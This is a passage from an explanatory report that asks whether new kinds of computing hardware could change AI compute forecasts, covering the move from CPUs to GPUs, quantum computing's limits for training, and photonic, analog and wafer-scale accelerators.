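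The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer series, from manual arithmetic and mechanical calculators to microprocessors, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He found that computers had improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Energy efficiency also kept improving as the hardware changed. According to Ho and colleagues, computation per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, a period that began with vacuum tubes and ended with integrated circuits.

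There are reasons to doubt that a forecaster can simply extend these trends and assume that some successor to the GPU will turn up. Nordhaus found that progress abruptly became much faster around the Second World War, so at least one change of machine coincided with a lasting change in the growth rate, though wartime research funding may also have contributed. Kurzweil's acceleration didn't continue, at least in GPUs, whose price-performance doubled only every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. His five technologies also all performed the same kind of arithmetic, so they are weak evidence about machines that don't.

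The trends in compute-centric models mostly come from much shorter series. Davidson's hardware data start in 2006 and cover only GPUs, all of them CMOS chips. Epoch AI's database of more than 180 AI accelerators leaves out CPUs (the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software), so it can't show what developers gained by switching to GPUs. GATE's hardware growth rate also comes from GPUs.

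So the risk of double counting depends on the data behind the trend. Adding a new kind of machine to Kurzweil's or Nordhaus's trend would count some of its benefit twice. A trend fitted to GPUs mostly avoids this problem, though it also includes some large changes in chip design.

### From CPUs to GPUs

The best recent test is the move of neural networks from CPUs to GPUs between about 2009 and 2012. CPUs are designed to run varied instructions quickly, whereas GPUs do many calculations in parallel, which suits the matrix multiplications in a neural network.

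Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009) that a GPU trained large networks up to 70 times faster than a dual-core CPU. The GPU cut the training time for a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Intel engineers tuned the code for both kinds of chip and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average across 14 common calculations. Intel sells CPUs, so it had an interest in that result, but comparing a carefully written GPU program with an ordinary CPU program does exaggerate the GPU's advantage.

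These estimates range from 0.4 to 1.8 OOMs. GPUs later improved by 0.12 OOMs a year, so the range equals between 3 and 15 years of ordinary progress. Neither study measured price-performance across the whole field, so the range is only a rough guide to how much H rose. Some of the higher figure probably belongs in S, since it reflects better code.

Adoption of GPUs took about three years. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition competition by a wide margin after training on two gaming GPUs for five to six days. Other researchers soon switched to GPUs.

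The change was quick partly because GPUs were already mass-produced for video games. Nvidia had released its CUDA software in 2007, which let programmers use GPUs for other calculations, and the chips were made in the same kinds of fab as CPUs. Neural networks were a tiny share of demand, so researchers could buy many times more GPUs without waiting for new factories. A machine built on a new physical principle would probably have none of these advantages, so three years looks optimistic for how fast it could spread.

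### Tensor cores and lower precision

Later gains came from changes within the GPU. In 2017, Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Its first chip with them, the V100, had a peak speed of about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 21 trillion for the P100 a year earlier. That is a sixfold gain in one generation, though only for matrix multiplication.

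Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated at the Hot Chips conference in 2023 that the speed of a single GPU at running AI models had increased 1,000-fold in ten years. He divided the gain into four parts:

| Source of the gain | Size |
|---|---|
| Simpler number formats, from 32 bits down to 8 | 16-fold |
| More complex instructions, including those for tensor cores | 12.5-fold |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5-fold |
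| Skipping calculations that involve zeros | 2-fold |

These are a manufacturer's figures for peak speed, and the chips also became more expensive, so H grew much less than 1,000-fold. Still, smaller transistors account for only 2.5-fold of the gain in peak speed, and changes in what the chip calculates and how it does so account for the other 400-fold.

Some of those changes can't be repeated for long. The 16-fold gain from number formats is what one would expect if the resources needed for multiplication rise with the square of the number of bits. By the same rule, moving from 8 bits to 4 would give another 4-fold gain, but after that few bits are left to remove. Extrapolating the GPU trend therefore assumes that engineers will keep finding new gains of similar size.

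The GPU trend probably already includes gains from new chip layouts or instructions that still use ordinary transistors, so a modeller shouldn't add them separately. Lower precision is an exception if the modeller uses Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year, because Epoch AI adjusts that figure for the number of bits.

### The hardware lottery

Researchers had the main ideas behind AlexNet long before 2012. AlexNet is a convolutional network, and researchers had trained networks of this type by the end of the 1980s, but the hardware of the time was too slow to show how well they could work at scale. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, calls this a "hardware lottery" in her 2020 essay of that name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

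The lottery makes H and S hard to separate. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress since 2012 comes from researchers finding methods that suit GPUs, and some of that progress would disappear on a different machine. Researchers may also have abandoned methods that would do well on other hardware. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, which use operations that GPUs and similar chips handle poorly.

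A new machine could therefore look worse in its first tests than it turns out to be. A modeller could represent this as an initial fall in S followed by unusually fast growth, as researchers learn which algorithms suit the machine. The lottery also favours GPUs, because researchers have little reason to develop algorithms for a machine that few people own, and few people will buy a machine that has no good algorithms.

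However, forecasters could use this reasoning to excuse almost any disappointing device. Before including a recovery in S, they should want to see at least one useful algorithm that runs well on the new machine and badly on GPUs.

### How often technology jumps

Other technologies offer some evidence about how abruptly a new machine might improve H. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas of technology. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented. A jump of at least 10 years was called substantial, one of at least 100 years large, and one that clearly departed from the earlier trend robust.

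They found substantial jumps in 20 of the 38 trends. Ten events caused large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), summarising the work, counts another five that caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages 2,085 years ahead of its trend.

These numbers overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even so, the average trend had only about one large, robust jump per thousand years of data.

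Several of the cases bear on how new hardware might affect H:

- **Performance can jump without cost.** Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly more cost-effective than other explosives. H measures cost-effectiveness, so a machine that sets speed records might not change it.
- **A new physical principle can arrive smoothly.** Transatlantic cables switched from copper to optical fibre in the 1980s without a jump of more than ten years in total bandwidth.
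- **The growth rate can change as well as the level.** In 1987, a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress. The pace of improvement in that temperature also went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.
- **A famous breakthrough may be a modest jump.** AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image-recognition errors, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

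The price of computation is not among the 21 areas. It improves so quickly that a jump must be very large to equal many years of progress. At growth rates between 32% and 49% a year, ten years of progress multiplies H by 16 to 54. A hundred years at even the lower rate multiplies it by a trillion, far above GATE's ceiling. Many of the largest jumps in the study came from trends that had barely moved for centuries, so they are weak evidence of how large a jump in H to expect. The estimates for the move to GPUs are a better guide, and only the highest of them passes the ten-year threshold.

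Davidson uses the same threshold when he tentatively gives a probability of about 6% to a substantial discontinuity in AI progress around the human level. This is different from the probability that new hardware will replace GPUs, because a new algorithm running on ordinary chips could cause such a jump, and new hardware could take over gradually without causing one. A forecaster needs a separate probability for the hardware, along with estimates of its effect on H and how long it would take to spread.

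## Judging whether quantum computers could replace GPUs

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two. Describing n qubits together takes 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, so 300 qubits need more numbers than there are particles in the known universe. The amplitudes only set the probability of each measurement outcome, and measuring n qubits yields only n ordinary bits. 300 qubits therefore can't store that much retrievable information, although popular accounts, such as Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025), often conclude that they could. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

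A quantum computer would be extremely slow at ordinary arithmetic. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) considers one that might exist within the next few decades, with 10,000 error-corrected qubits that each do an operation every 10 microseconds. Multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers takes 200 of these operations in a row and about 470 qubits, most of which only prepare special states that the multiplication uses up. The machine therefore has room for 21 multipliers, which together do about 10,500 multiplications a second, compared with about 2 × 10^14 for Nvidia's A100 GPU.

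To match GATE's starting price-performance of 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar on such work, this quantum computer would have to cost less than a millionth of a dollar. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on an American research workshop, concludes that quantum operations are unlikely to become faster than those of ordinary ("classical") computers, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer operations.

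To replace GPUs in training, a quantum computer would have to meet four conditions:

1. A quantum algorithm needs far fewer operations for the actual work of training.
2. Data and parameters go into the machine quickly enough to preserve the saving.
3. The trained parameters come out in a form that people can use.
4. The whole job costs less than it would on GPUs.

### How large the speed-up has to be

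Many proposed quantum algorithms offer a quadratic speed-up, which means that a job of N² steps on a classical computer takes only about N steps on a quantum one. Suppose a GPU does 10^15 operations a second, a quantum computer does 10^5, and each step takes 1,000 operations. Then

quantum time = N × 1,000/10^5 = N × 10^−2 seconds

GPU time = N² × 1,000/10^15 = N² × 10^−12 seconds

Both machines take 10^8 seconds, or about three years, when N is 10^10, and the GPU is faster on any shorter job.

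Developers also train on many GPUs at once. At full speed, 100,000 of these GPUs would finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The table shows how long one quantum computer would take if the speed-up applied to every step of that run.

| Speed-up | Job length at which it overtakes one GPU | Time for the whole training run |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (N² steps become N) | 3.2 years | 220 years |
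| Cubic (N³ become N) | 17 minutes | 9 days |
| Quartic (N⁴ become N) | 22 seconds | 2.3 hours |

A quadratic speed-up is useless here, while a cubic one would transform AI training if anyone found an algorithm that provided it.

Hoefler and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different calculation. They require the quantum computer to win within 10^6 seconds, or about two weeks, and calculate how many operations each step can contain:

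M ≤ 10^6 × (t_c/t_q^k)^(1/(k−1))

M is the number of operations per step, and t_c and t_q are the seconds one operation takes on the classical and quantum machines, respectively. k is 2 for a quadratic speed-up, 3 for a cubic one and 4 for a quartic one. The classical machine in this comparison is a specialised chip that has as many transistors as an A100 and could do 5.5 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second.

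With a quadratic speed-up, M, the maximum number of operations per step, is 0.2. A step needs at least one operation, so the quantum computer can't overtake the GPU within the time allowed. M is about 45,800 for a cubic speed-up and 2.8 million for a quartic one.

If each step takes 1,000 operations, their figures put the quadratic break-even at about 160 years instead of three. Most of the difference comes from their slower quantum computer, because the break-even time rises with the square of the time per quantum operation. A machine 100 times slower would need jobs 10,000 times longer to break even.

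They also chose assumptions that favour quantum computers. They allow only one classical chip, let any qubit interact directly with any other, and count only the multiplications. All three worked at Microsoft, which is developing quantum computers, so they had no obvious reason to be pessimistic. They still list many current approaches to quantum machine learning among the likely dead ends.

Quantum computers would compare better with GPUs if the operations within a step had to run one after another, because a GPU would then waste most of its capacity. Hoefler and colleagues find that a step could contain several thousand operations in that case, but they call this scenario extremely unrealistic. It is especially unrealistic for neural networks, whose calculations can mostly run in parallel.

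The size of the speed-up also largely determines how much the quantum computer is worth to a developer. If the computer in the example ran one job continuously for a year with a quadratic speed-up, it would do the work of a third of an H100 GPU, making it worth less than $10,000. With a cubic speed-up, it would match about a billion H100s and be worth almost any price.

### Getting data in and answers out

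Hoefler and colleagues estimate that the quantum computer they model could read or write about 1 gigabit a second, compared with 10,000 gigabits for a GPU. At that speed, loading a trillion 16-bit parameters once would take about four and a half hours. If training needed 100,000 updates and the machine had to reload the parameters for each one, loading alone would take about 50 years. Training a language model takes a lot of computation on a lot of data, whereas Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will suit problems that need a lot of computation on little data.

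Some algorithms try to avoid this by storing data in the amplitudes. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, enough to hold one for each parameter. The best-known algorithm of this kind is HHL, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd invented in 2008. It solves a system of n linear equations, Ax = b, in a time that grows roughly like

log(n) × κ × s/ε

Here s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of the matrix A, ε is the error the user will tolerate, and κ measures how sensitive the solution is to small changes. A classical computer needs at least n steps just to write down the answer, so HHL seems exponentially faster.

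The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why this can be misleading in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay that the journal *Nature Physics* published as *Read the fine print* (2015). The exponential speed-up survives only under four conditions:

- The computer can quickly turn the vector b into a quantum state. This usually requires a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer read many stored numbers at once.
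- It can quickly apply the matrix A, for instance because nearly all of A's entries are zero.
- κ stays small as the problem grows.
- The user wants only a summary of the solution, such as the location of its largest entries. Learning a specific entry generally means repeating the algorithm about n times.

The last condition is a serious problem for training, because a developer needs the parameters themselves to run the model on ordinary chips. The QRAM also has to be passive. Aaronson points out that if each stored number needed its own active processor, those processors could solve the equations in about log² n steps without a quantum computer.

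He also shows how accounting for an algorithm's conditions can shrink its speed-up. A 2013 quantum algorithm assigns an item to one of two groups in about log(mn)/ε steps, for groups of m items with n features each and an error of ε. If QRAM supplies the data in the simplest way, the algorithm fails when a few entries are much larger than the rest. When no entries dominate like this, a classical computer can sample entries at random and get the answer in about log(mn)/ε² steps. For an error of 1%, the classical computer needs 100 times as many steps, a gap that a GPU would easily make up.

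### Classical algorithms that catch up

Aaronson warned that classical sampling might also match other quantum algorithms. One of the most promising was Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash's 2016 algorithm for recommending products, which included its own method for loading the data. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) presents a classical algorithm that is only polynomially slower. Tang had originally been trying to prove that no classical algorithm could come close to the quantum one.

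She realized that the data structure used to prepare the quantum states also helps a classical computer. It stores sums of squared entries, so a classical program can use it to pick large entries more often than small ones. A small sample chosen this way contains enough information to approximate the whole table of preferences, so the program never has to read most of the table.

A "polynomially slower" algorithm can still be much slower. Tang's bound on the running time contains a factor of roughly 10^12 for a table with about ten important patterns. She suspected that better analysis would reduce it, and later work did. In *Quantum-inspired classical algorithms for principal component analysis and supervised clustering* (2018), she matched two more quantum algorithms in the same way, including the 2013 method for assigning items to groups.

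The remaining advantage could be large enough to matter. In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) measure a matrix by a number ρ, whose square is roughly the number of independent patterns in the matrix. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed κ, the quantum algorithms look up data roughly ρ times, and the best classical ones roughly ρ⁴ times. They prove that no classical algorithm with Tang's kind of access to the data can do substantially better in the worst case. A quartic speed-up is ample by Hoefler and colleagues' standard.

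However, the proof counts only lookups, not the steps needed to build the data structure. The matrices in the proof have about ρ² rows and ρ² columns, so about ρ⁴ entries. Loading a matrix therefore takes about as many steps as the classical algorithm needs to solve the problem. The quantum computer has an advantage only if it can reuse the stored matrix many times, but a neural network's parameters change at every training step.

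GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the main proof, and Chakrabarti and colleagues then verified it. If AI can make such progress in quantum algorithms, the fact that human researchers haven't found a good quantum algorithm for training is somewhat weaker evidence that none exists.

*An Exponential Separation Between Quantum and Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Linear Systems* (2024) proves that quantum algorithms can still be exponentially faster than classical algorithms like Tang's when a matrix has a small κ and nearly all entries in each of its rows and columns are zero. Ordinary neural networks have mostly nonzero parameters, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. A proposal for quantum training has to make the network sparse first.

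### Training a quantum circuit instead

A developer could also replace the neural network with a quantum circuit whose settings a classical computer adjusts to reduce the loss. These "variational" circuits don't necessarily need large error-corrected machines, so researchers hoped they would be useful early.

*A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues, 2024) describes a major obstacle to training quantum circuits. In many circuits, the loss is almost the same for nearly all settings, and the differences shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows. The training program then has no usable signal for which way to adjust the settings.

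Suppose the variance of the loss is 1/2^n for n qubits. With 50 qubits, typical differences in the loss are about 3 × 10^−8, and measuring a difference that small takes about 10^15 runs of the circuit. At 1,000 runs a second, a single measurement of the loss would take more than 30,000 years.

Some circuits avoid barren plateaus, but *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) found that this often removes the reason to use a quantum computer. The plateaus appear because the calculation spreads over an exponentially large space of possible states. The usual ways to avoid them confine the relevant part of the calculation to a much smaller space, which a classical computer can then simulate. In some cases the classical computer first needs data from a quantum one, but it can do all the training afterwards.

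Cerezo and colleagues checked widely used methods case by case but didn't prove that this always happens, and they constructed one exception, which they call highly contrived. A good choice of starting settings might let training succeed in a landscape that is flat on average, and some classical simulations that are possible in principle could take too much computing power to run. Neural networks worked much better in practice than theory could explain, so larger quantum machines could surprise researchers in the same way. Until they do, forecasters have no measured speed-up to put into a model.

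### The best evidence for quantum training

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*, made the most direct proposal, which applies to the gradient descent that developers already use:

1. Train a network on ordinary computers, then keep only the largest 10% of its parameters.
2. Rewrite the rest of the training as a system of linear equations. Gradient descent isn't linear, so the system also has to track products of the parameters, up to some limit.
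3. Load the remaining parameters and solve the system with a version of HHL.
4. Measure the result many times to recover the new parameters.

They prove that the time needed to train a network with n parameters for T steps grows in proportion to T or T², but only as a power of log n. If all else were equal, training a network a thousand times larger would take only slightly longer.

The proof assumes that the network is sparse, that each training step is small, and that training is "dissipative", meaning roughly that errors shrink as it proceeds. Liu and colleagues tested the last assumption by simulating the method on ordinary computers, with an image classifier of 7 million parameters. Errors shrank at first and then grew exponentially. Taking the parameters out and reloading them every 100 steps limited the growth but made the classifier less accurate. For a network of 103 million parameters,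 they checked only whether the loss curved in the right way. They claim only that their method scales better than the classical methods they know of.

*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026) estimates the full runtime of a method of this kind. Under its assumptions, the quantum computer overtakes classical ones only for networks with more than 10^20 parameters and jobs longer than 10^19 seconds, or about 300 billion years. Cotra's estimate for a network as powerful as a brain was 3 × 10^14 parameters. Better methods could reduce these figures a great deal, but they would have to shorten the time by a factor of about 10^12 to bring it down to a few months.

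*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent result, which concerns memory instead of speed. Its method avoids QRAM because the classical processors needed to run QRAM could often do the task themselves. The quantum computer reads one random data point at a time, slightly adjusts its qubits, and discards the data point. After enough data, the combined adjustments approximate looking up the whole data set at once.

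They prove that a quantum computer can classify items this way, or summarise them by their main pattern, using a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log N, where N is the size of the problem. A classical computer that sees the same number of data points needs memory almost proportional to N. The proof assumes that the data meet certain conditions, such as having mostly zero entries, but it doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard for classical computers. The classical memory requirement applies to algorithms that must handle every data set meeting those conditions.

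Using film reviews and measurements of gene activity in blood cells, they estimated that fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits could match classical methods that store 10,000 to a million times as many numbers. They didn't run the task on a quantum computer or compare their method with classical ones designed for these data sets.

The saving is small in absolute terms, because a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes at 32 bits each and would fit on any phone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. The method would matter more for data too large to store, but such data also take a long time to read. If N were 10^15 and the machine read one data point every 10 microseconds, it would need about 300 years. Zhao and colleagues suggest that running many of the adjustments in parallel could greatly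 reduce the time.

Their tasks are also much simpler than training a language model. The classifier draws a single flat boundary between two groups, whereas a neural network learns many layers of features. A forecaster could take the result as good evidence that quantum computers can learn from ordinary data and still leave H unchanged for training large models.

*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025) considers models that produce new outputs, as language models do. It defines an advantage as learning to generate the desired outputs substantially better than any classical computer could, and illustrates this with three tasks. The outputs can include ordinary data, quantum states and quantum circuits. An advantage in producing quantum states or circuits could be valuable to physicists, but wouldn't show that a quantum computer can write text better or more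 cheaply.

### Quantum machines in late 2026

All the algorithms that might speed up gradient descent need long calculations, and qubits are easily disturbed. Roughly one in 1,000 fails, according to Live Science's *World's 1st fault-tolerant quantum computer launching this year* (2024). Engineers therefore spread the information in one logical qubit over several physical ones to detect and repair errors. Once physical errors are rare enough, adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable.

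In October 2026, Quantinuum (2026) announced the lowest logical error rate so far. Its Helios computer has 98 physical qubits, each a charged barium atom, and used up to 37 of them for one logical qubit. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* reports that the logical qubit had about five errors per million rounds of error checking, compared with 772 per million for Google's Willow chip.

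The 99.9995% figure in The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) measures memory, not computation. The article also reports that a simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000. At that rate, the computer could do about 14,000 such operations before an error became likely.

Other groups have used more logical qubits. IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes. IBM describes the task as beyond the practical reach of classical computers, but it is designed to produce random samples that are hard to imitate, so it has no direct use in training. Such claims can also be overturned. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes an earlier quantum calculation on a model of a magnet that beat brute-force classical methods, but other researchers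 later reproduced the results with cleverer classical methods.

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates how many operations useful work would take. The table compares these estimates with figures for current machines and for the hypothetical training run from the break-even calculation.

| Calculation | Quantum operations |
|---|---|
| IBM's demonstration | About 2,400 two-qubit operations |
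| Helios, before a two-qubit error becomes likely | About 14,000 |
| Early practical uses, such as certified random numbers | 10^6 to 10^9 |
| Broad practical uses, such as chemistry and materials | 10^9 to 10^12 |
| Training run with a quartic speed-up | 8 × 10^8 |
| Training run with a quadratic speed-up | 7 × 10^14 |

The figures in the training-run rows are too low because they count arithmetic operations, each of which would take many basic quantum operations. Even by these figures, today's machines are about five orders of magnitude short of what a quartic speed-up would need.

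Quantinuum plans to release a general-purpose error-corrected computer, Apollo, by 2029. It also projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with an error rate of one in a trillion. Helios's errors fell about 12-fold each time the logical qubit grew to the next size, from 7 to 19 to 37 physical qubits. If that continued, six or seven more steps would reach one in a trillion, with roughly 270 to 330 physical qubits for each logical one. The projection therefore follows from the measurements, but it extends a two-step trend by six or seven more steps, and to a machine with 300 times as many qubits as Helios.

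Outside researchers were impressed but cautious. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech said it is not yet clear whether error rates will stay as low during more complex operations. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories expects that a scaled-up version could do useful error-corrected work with fewer than a million physical qubits. Dolev Bluvstein, who led a 448-atom experiment at Harvard in 2025, told the Harvard Gazette that many technical challenges remain on the way to millions of qubits.

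Developers' roadmaps are a poor substitute for independent forecasts. In 2024 the start-up QuEra was planning a machine with 10,000 physical qubits for 2026, but the Harvard experiment it collaborated on used only 448 in late 2025. Forecasts also need to distinguish between machines built for the first useful applications and those that could compete with GPUs. Roughly 100 logical qubits might be enough for the first applications, and Quantinuum hopes to reach that number around 2029. The computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagine has 10,000 logical qubits, which would take about 3 million physical qubits at Quantinuum's projected ratio, and even this machine fails to beat GPUs with a quadratic speed-up. Faster progress in hardware would not bring quantum training much closer without a better algorithm.

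### Better ordinary chips through quantum simulation

Quantum computers might still affect AI by helping engineers design better GPUs. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications, because quantum computers can simulate quantum systems exponentially faster than classical computers and need little data to do so. A description of a few dozen atoms is tiny compared with a training set, and the user may want only one number, such as a material's conductivity.

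A quantum computer wouldn't solve every such problem. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) explains that finding a system's lowest possible energy is probably hard even for quantum computers. But they can efficiently simulate cooling the system until it settles into a state where no small change would lower its energy, which is probably hard for classical computers. Finding such a state may often be enough, since real materials also settle into such states as they cool.

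In a compute-centric model, better materials would enter through hardware research and raise the growth rate of H. The effect depends on how much of that research is simulation. Suppose the share is 10% and quantum computers make that part unlimited and free. Under Davidson's production function, research effort would then be multiplied by at most 1/0.9³, a 37% increase. Chips would improve up to 37% faster if λ is 1, but only up to about 5% faster with GATE's λ of 0.14.

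At the recent rate of 0.17 OOMs a year, a 37% increase adds about 0.06 OOMs a year. Over ten years, developers would gain 0.6 OOMs, or about six months of progress if effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year. The 10% share is only an illustration, but the gain would be modest for any small share, because engineers would still have to make the new material, test it, and find a way to produce it reliably in a fab.

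Materials also account for only part of the progress in chips, as the breakdown by Nvidia's chief scientist showed. Simulation could do more if it led to a transistor that used much less energy, and such a transistor would raise the ceiling in GATE. Quantum computers would first have to be able to do the 10^9 to 10^12 operations that materials problems need, and development and factory construction would then take several years before there was any benefit.

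## Judging photonic, analog and other alternatives to GPUs

Most other alternatives to GPUs would do much the same calculations as a GPU while using less energy to move data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that reading a 64-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, whereas an arithmetic operation on the processor takes only a few. These figures are for an older manufacturing process, but moving data still accounts for most of the energy used.

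Data movement matters most when a language model generates text. The model produces one token at a time, and the GPU has to reload the model's parameters, or weights, from memory for each one. Unless the GPU is serving many users at once, most of its arithmetic circuits sit idle while the data loads. When the model processes a prompt, the GPU can load each weight once and use it on many tokens, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. Training is more like processing a prompt, because it also handles many tokens together.

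### Wafer-scale and SRAM-based processors

Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer, which other companies would cut into dozens of chips. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, a fast memory that sits beside the circuits that use it. Groq's chips also keep weights in SRAM, but each holds only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 576 of them.

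*MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the WSE-3 with Nvidia's H200 GPU. With settings chosen for speed, the WSE-3 generated text 4.5 to 7 times faster for each user. With settings chosen for total output, one WSE-3 generated 0.6 to 2.3 times as much text as 20 H200s, which use about the same power, but the GPUs processed prompts 9 to 22 times faster. Some of these results are projections, because the researchers ran only parts of the two larger models and assumed, in the GPUs' favour, that 20 GPUs do 20 times the work of one.

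The wafer is weak at reading prompts, so Cerebras now uses AMD's GPUs for that job in its own cloud, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*. This weakness also suggests that wafers would be poor value for training, although they can do it. *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems* (2026) describes how an outside memory sends the wafer one layer's weights at a time.

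H depends on price. Lupa.cz's *Takto vypadá největší čip na světě* puts a WSE-3 at $2 million to $3 million, while 20 H200s would cost $600,000 if each cost as much as an H100. The wafer's best result for total output is 2.3 times as much text as the GPUs produce, but at $2 million that is only about 0.7 times as much per dollar. With the settings for speed, it produces up to 13 times as much text, or about 4 times as much per dollar. Wafers therefore seem worth buying mainly for customers who will pay for fast answers.

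### Chips with a model built in

A chip doesn't have to load a model's weights if its circuits already contain them. The HC1, a chip of this kind from the start-up Taalas, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas claims more than 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, based on its own tests. Part of that speed comes from storing each weight in only 3 to 6 bits, which "clearly impacts model quality" according to *Taalas HC1*, a post by a contractor for the company.

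Such a chip can't train a model. Users can adapt the HC1 with small add-ons, as CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) explains, but replacing the model means making a new chip. That takes about two months, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), which reports that AMD bought Taalas for up to $2.9 billion.

In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a larger version for a model with 120 billion parameters. The main obstacle is the cost of photomasks, the stencils used to print circuits. Because every part of the model is different, a simple design would need about $6 billion of masks. They instead put the weights in the upper wiring layers so that the chips could share most of their masks. This cut the estimated one-off cost to $184 million.

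The design's estimated throughput is 5,555 times that of an H100, based on a detailed layout rather than a finished chip. Its estimated throughput per dollar of total cost over three years, with new weights every year, is 8.6 times that of the H100. The 5,555-fold figure comes from comparing 16 custom chips with one H100 that generates only 45 tokens a second. In the *MeshRT* tests, a single H200 running the same model generated about 860 tokens a second when it served several users at once.

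### Analog computing in memory

Analog chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The inputs are voltages, each cell multiplies its voltage by its weight, and the resulting currents add up along a shared wire. An array of these cells multiplies a whole matrix by a vector in one step without moving the weights, which saves energy on both arithmetic and data movement.

Most of the impressive numbers come from calculations and simulations. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that an analog array would use about 0.3 millijoules per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, not counting the energy needed to convert signals between analog and digital. *PICNIC* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a design that combines in-memory computing with optical links and finds 57 times the energy efficiency of an H100.

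A real chip running a real model, described in *A 14.08-to-135.69Token/s ReRAM-on-Logic Stacked Outlier-Free Large-Language-Model Accelerator* (2026), used 123 millijoules per token, about 400 times the 0.3 millijoules calculated for a model of the same size. The chip doesn't test the analog calculation, because its designers used an old manufacturing process and computed digitally, with resistive memory only for storage.

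Analog arrays also have to hold enough weights. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) presents a flash-memory design that fits 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a trillion weights would cover about four and a half wafers. The HC1, which builds its weights into digital circuits, fits roughly 10 million per square millimetre, so analog computing doesn't currently have a density advantage over that approach.

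Training on these arrays is harder than running a finished model because training changes the weights many thousands of times, and the memory cells tend to wear out and are often slow to rewrite. Even running a model trained on GPUs takes extra work. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) presents a way to adapt language models to analog hardware without retraining all their weights.

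### Photonic processors

Photonic processors encode numbers in the brightness, phase or other properties of light, and multiply them as the light passes through optical components. This could make multiplication faster and more energy-efficient. But the numbers usually start and end in electronic memory, so the processor has to convert them to light and back.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments used real devices, mostly on small tasks:

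- *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025) reports 262 trillion operations a second and 92.14% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits. That speed is about a quarter of an H100's, and a very simple digital classifier reaches similar accuracy.
- *Versatile silicon integrated photonic processor* (2025) reports 93.33% accuracy on a classic set of 150 flower measurements, at a precision of about 7 bits. Its researchers also trained a network on the photonic device.
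- *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a wider range of work, including medical images and content generation with a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The researchers had to include the device's measured flaws in training.

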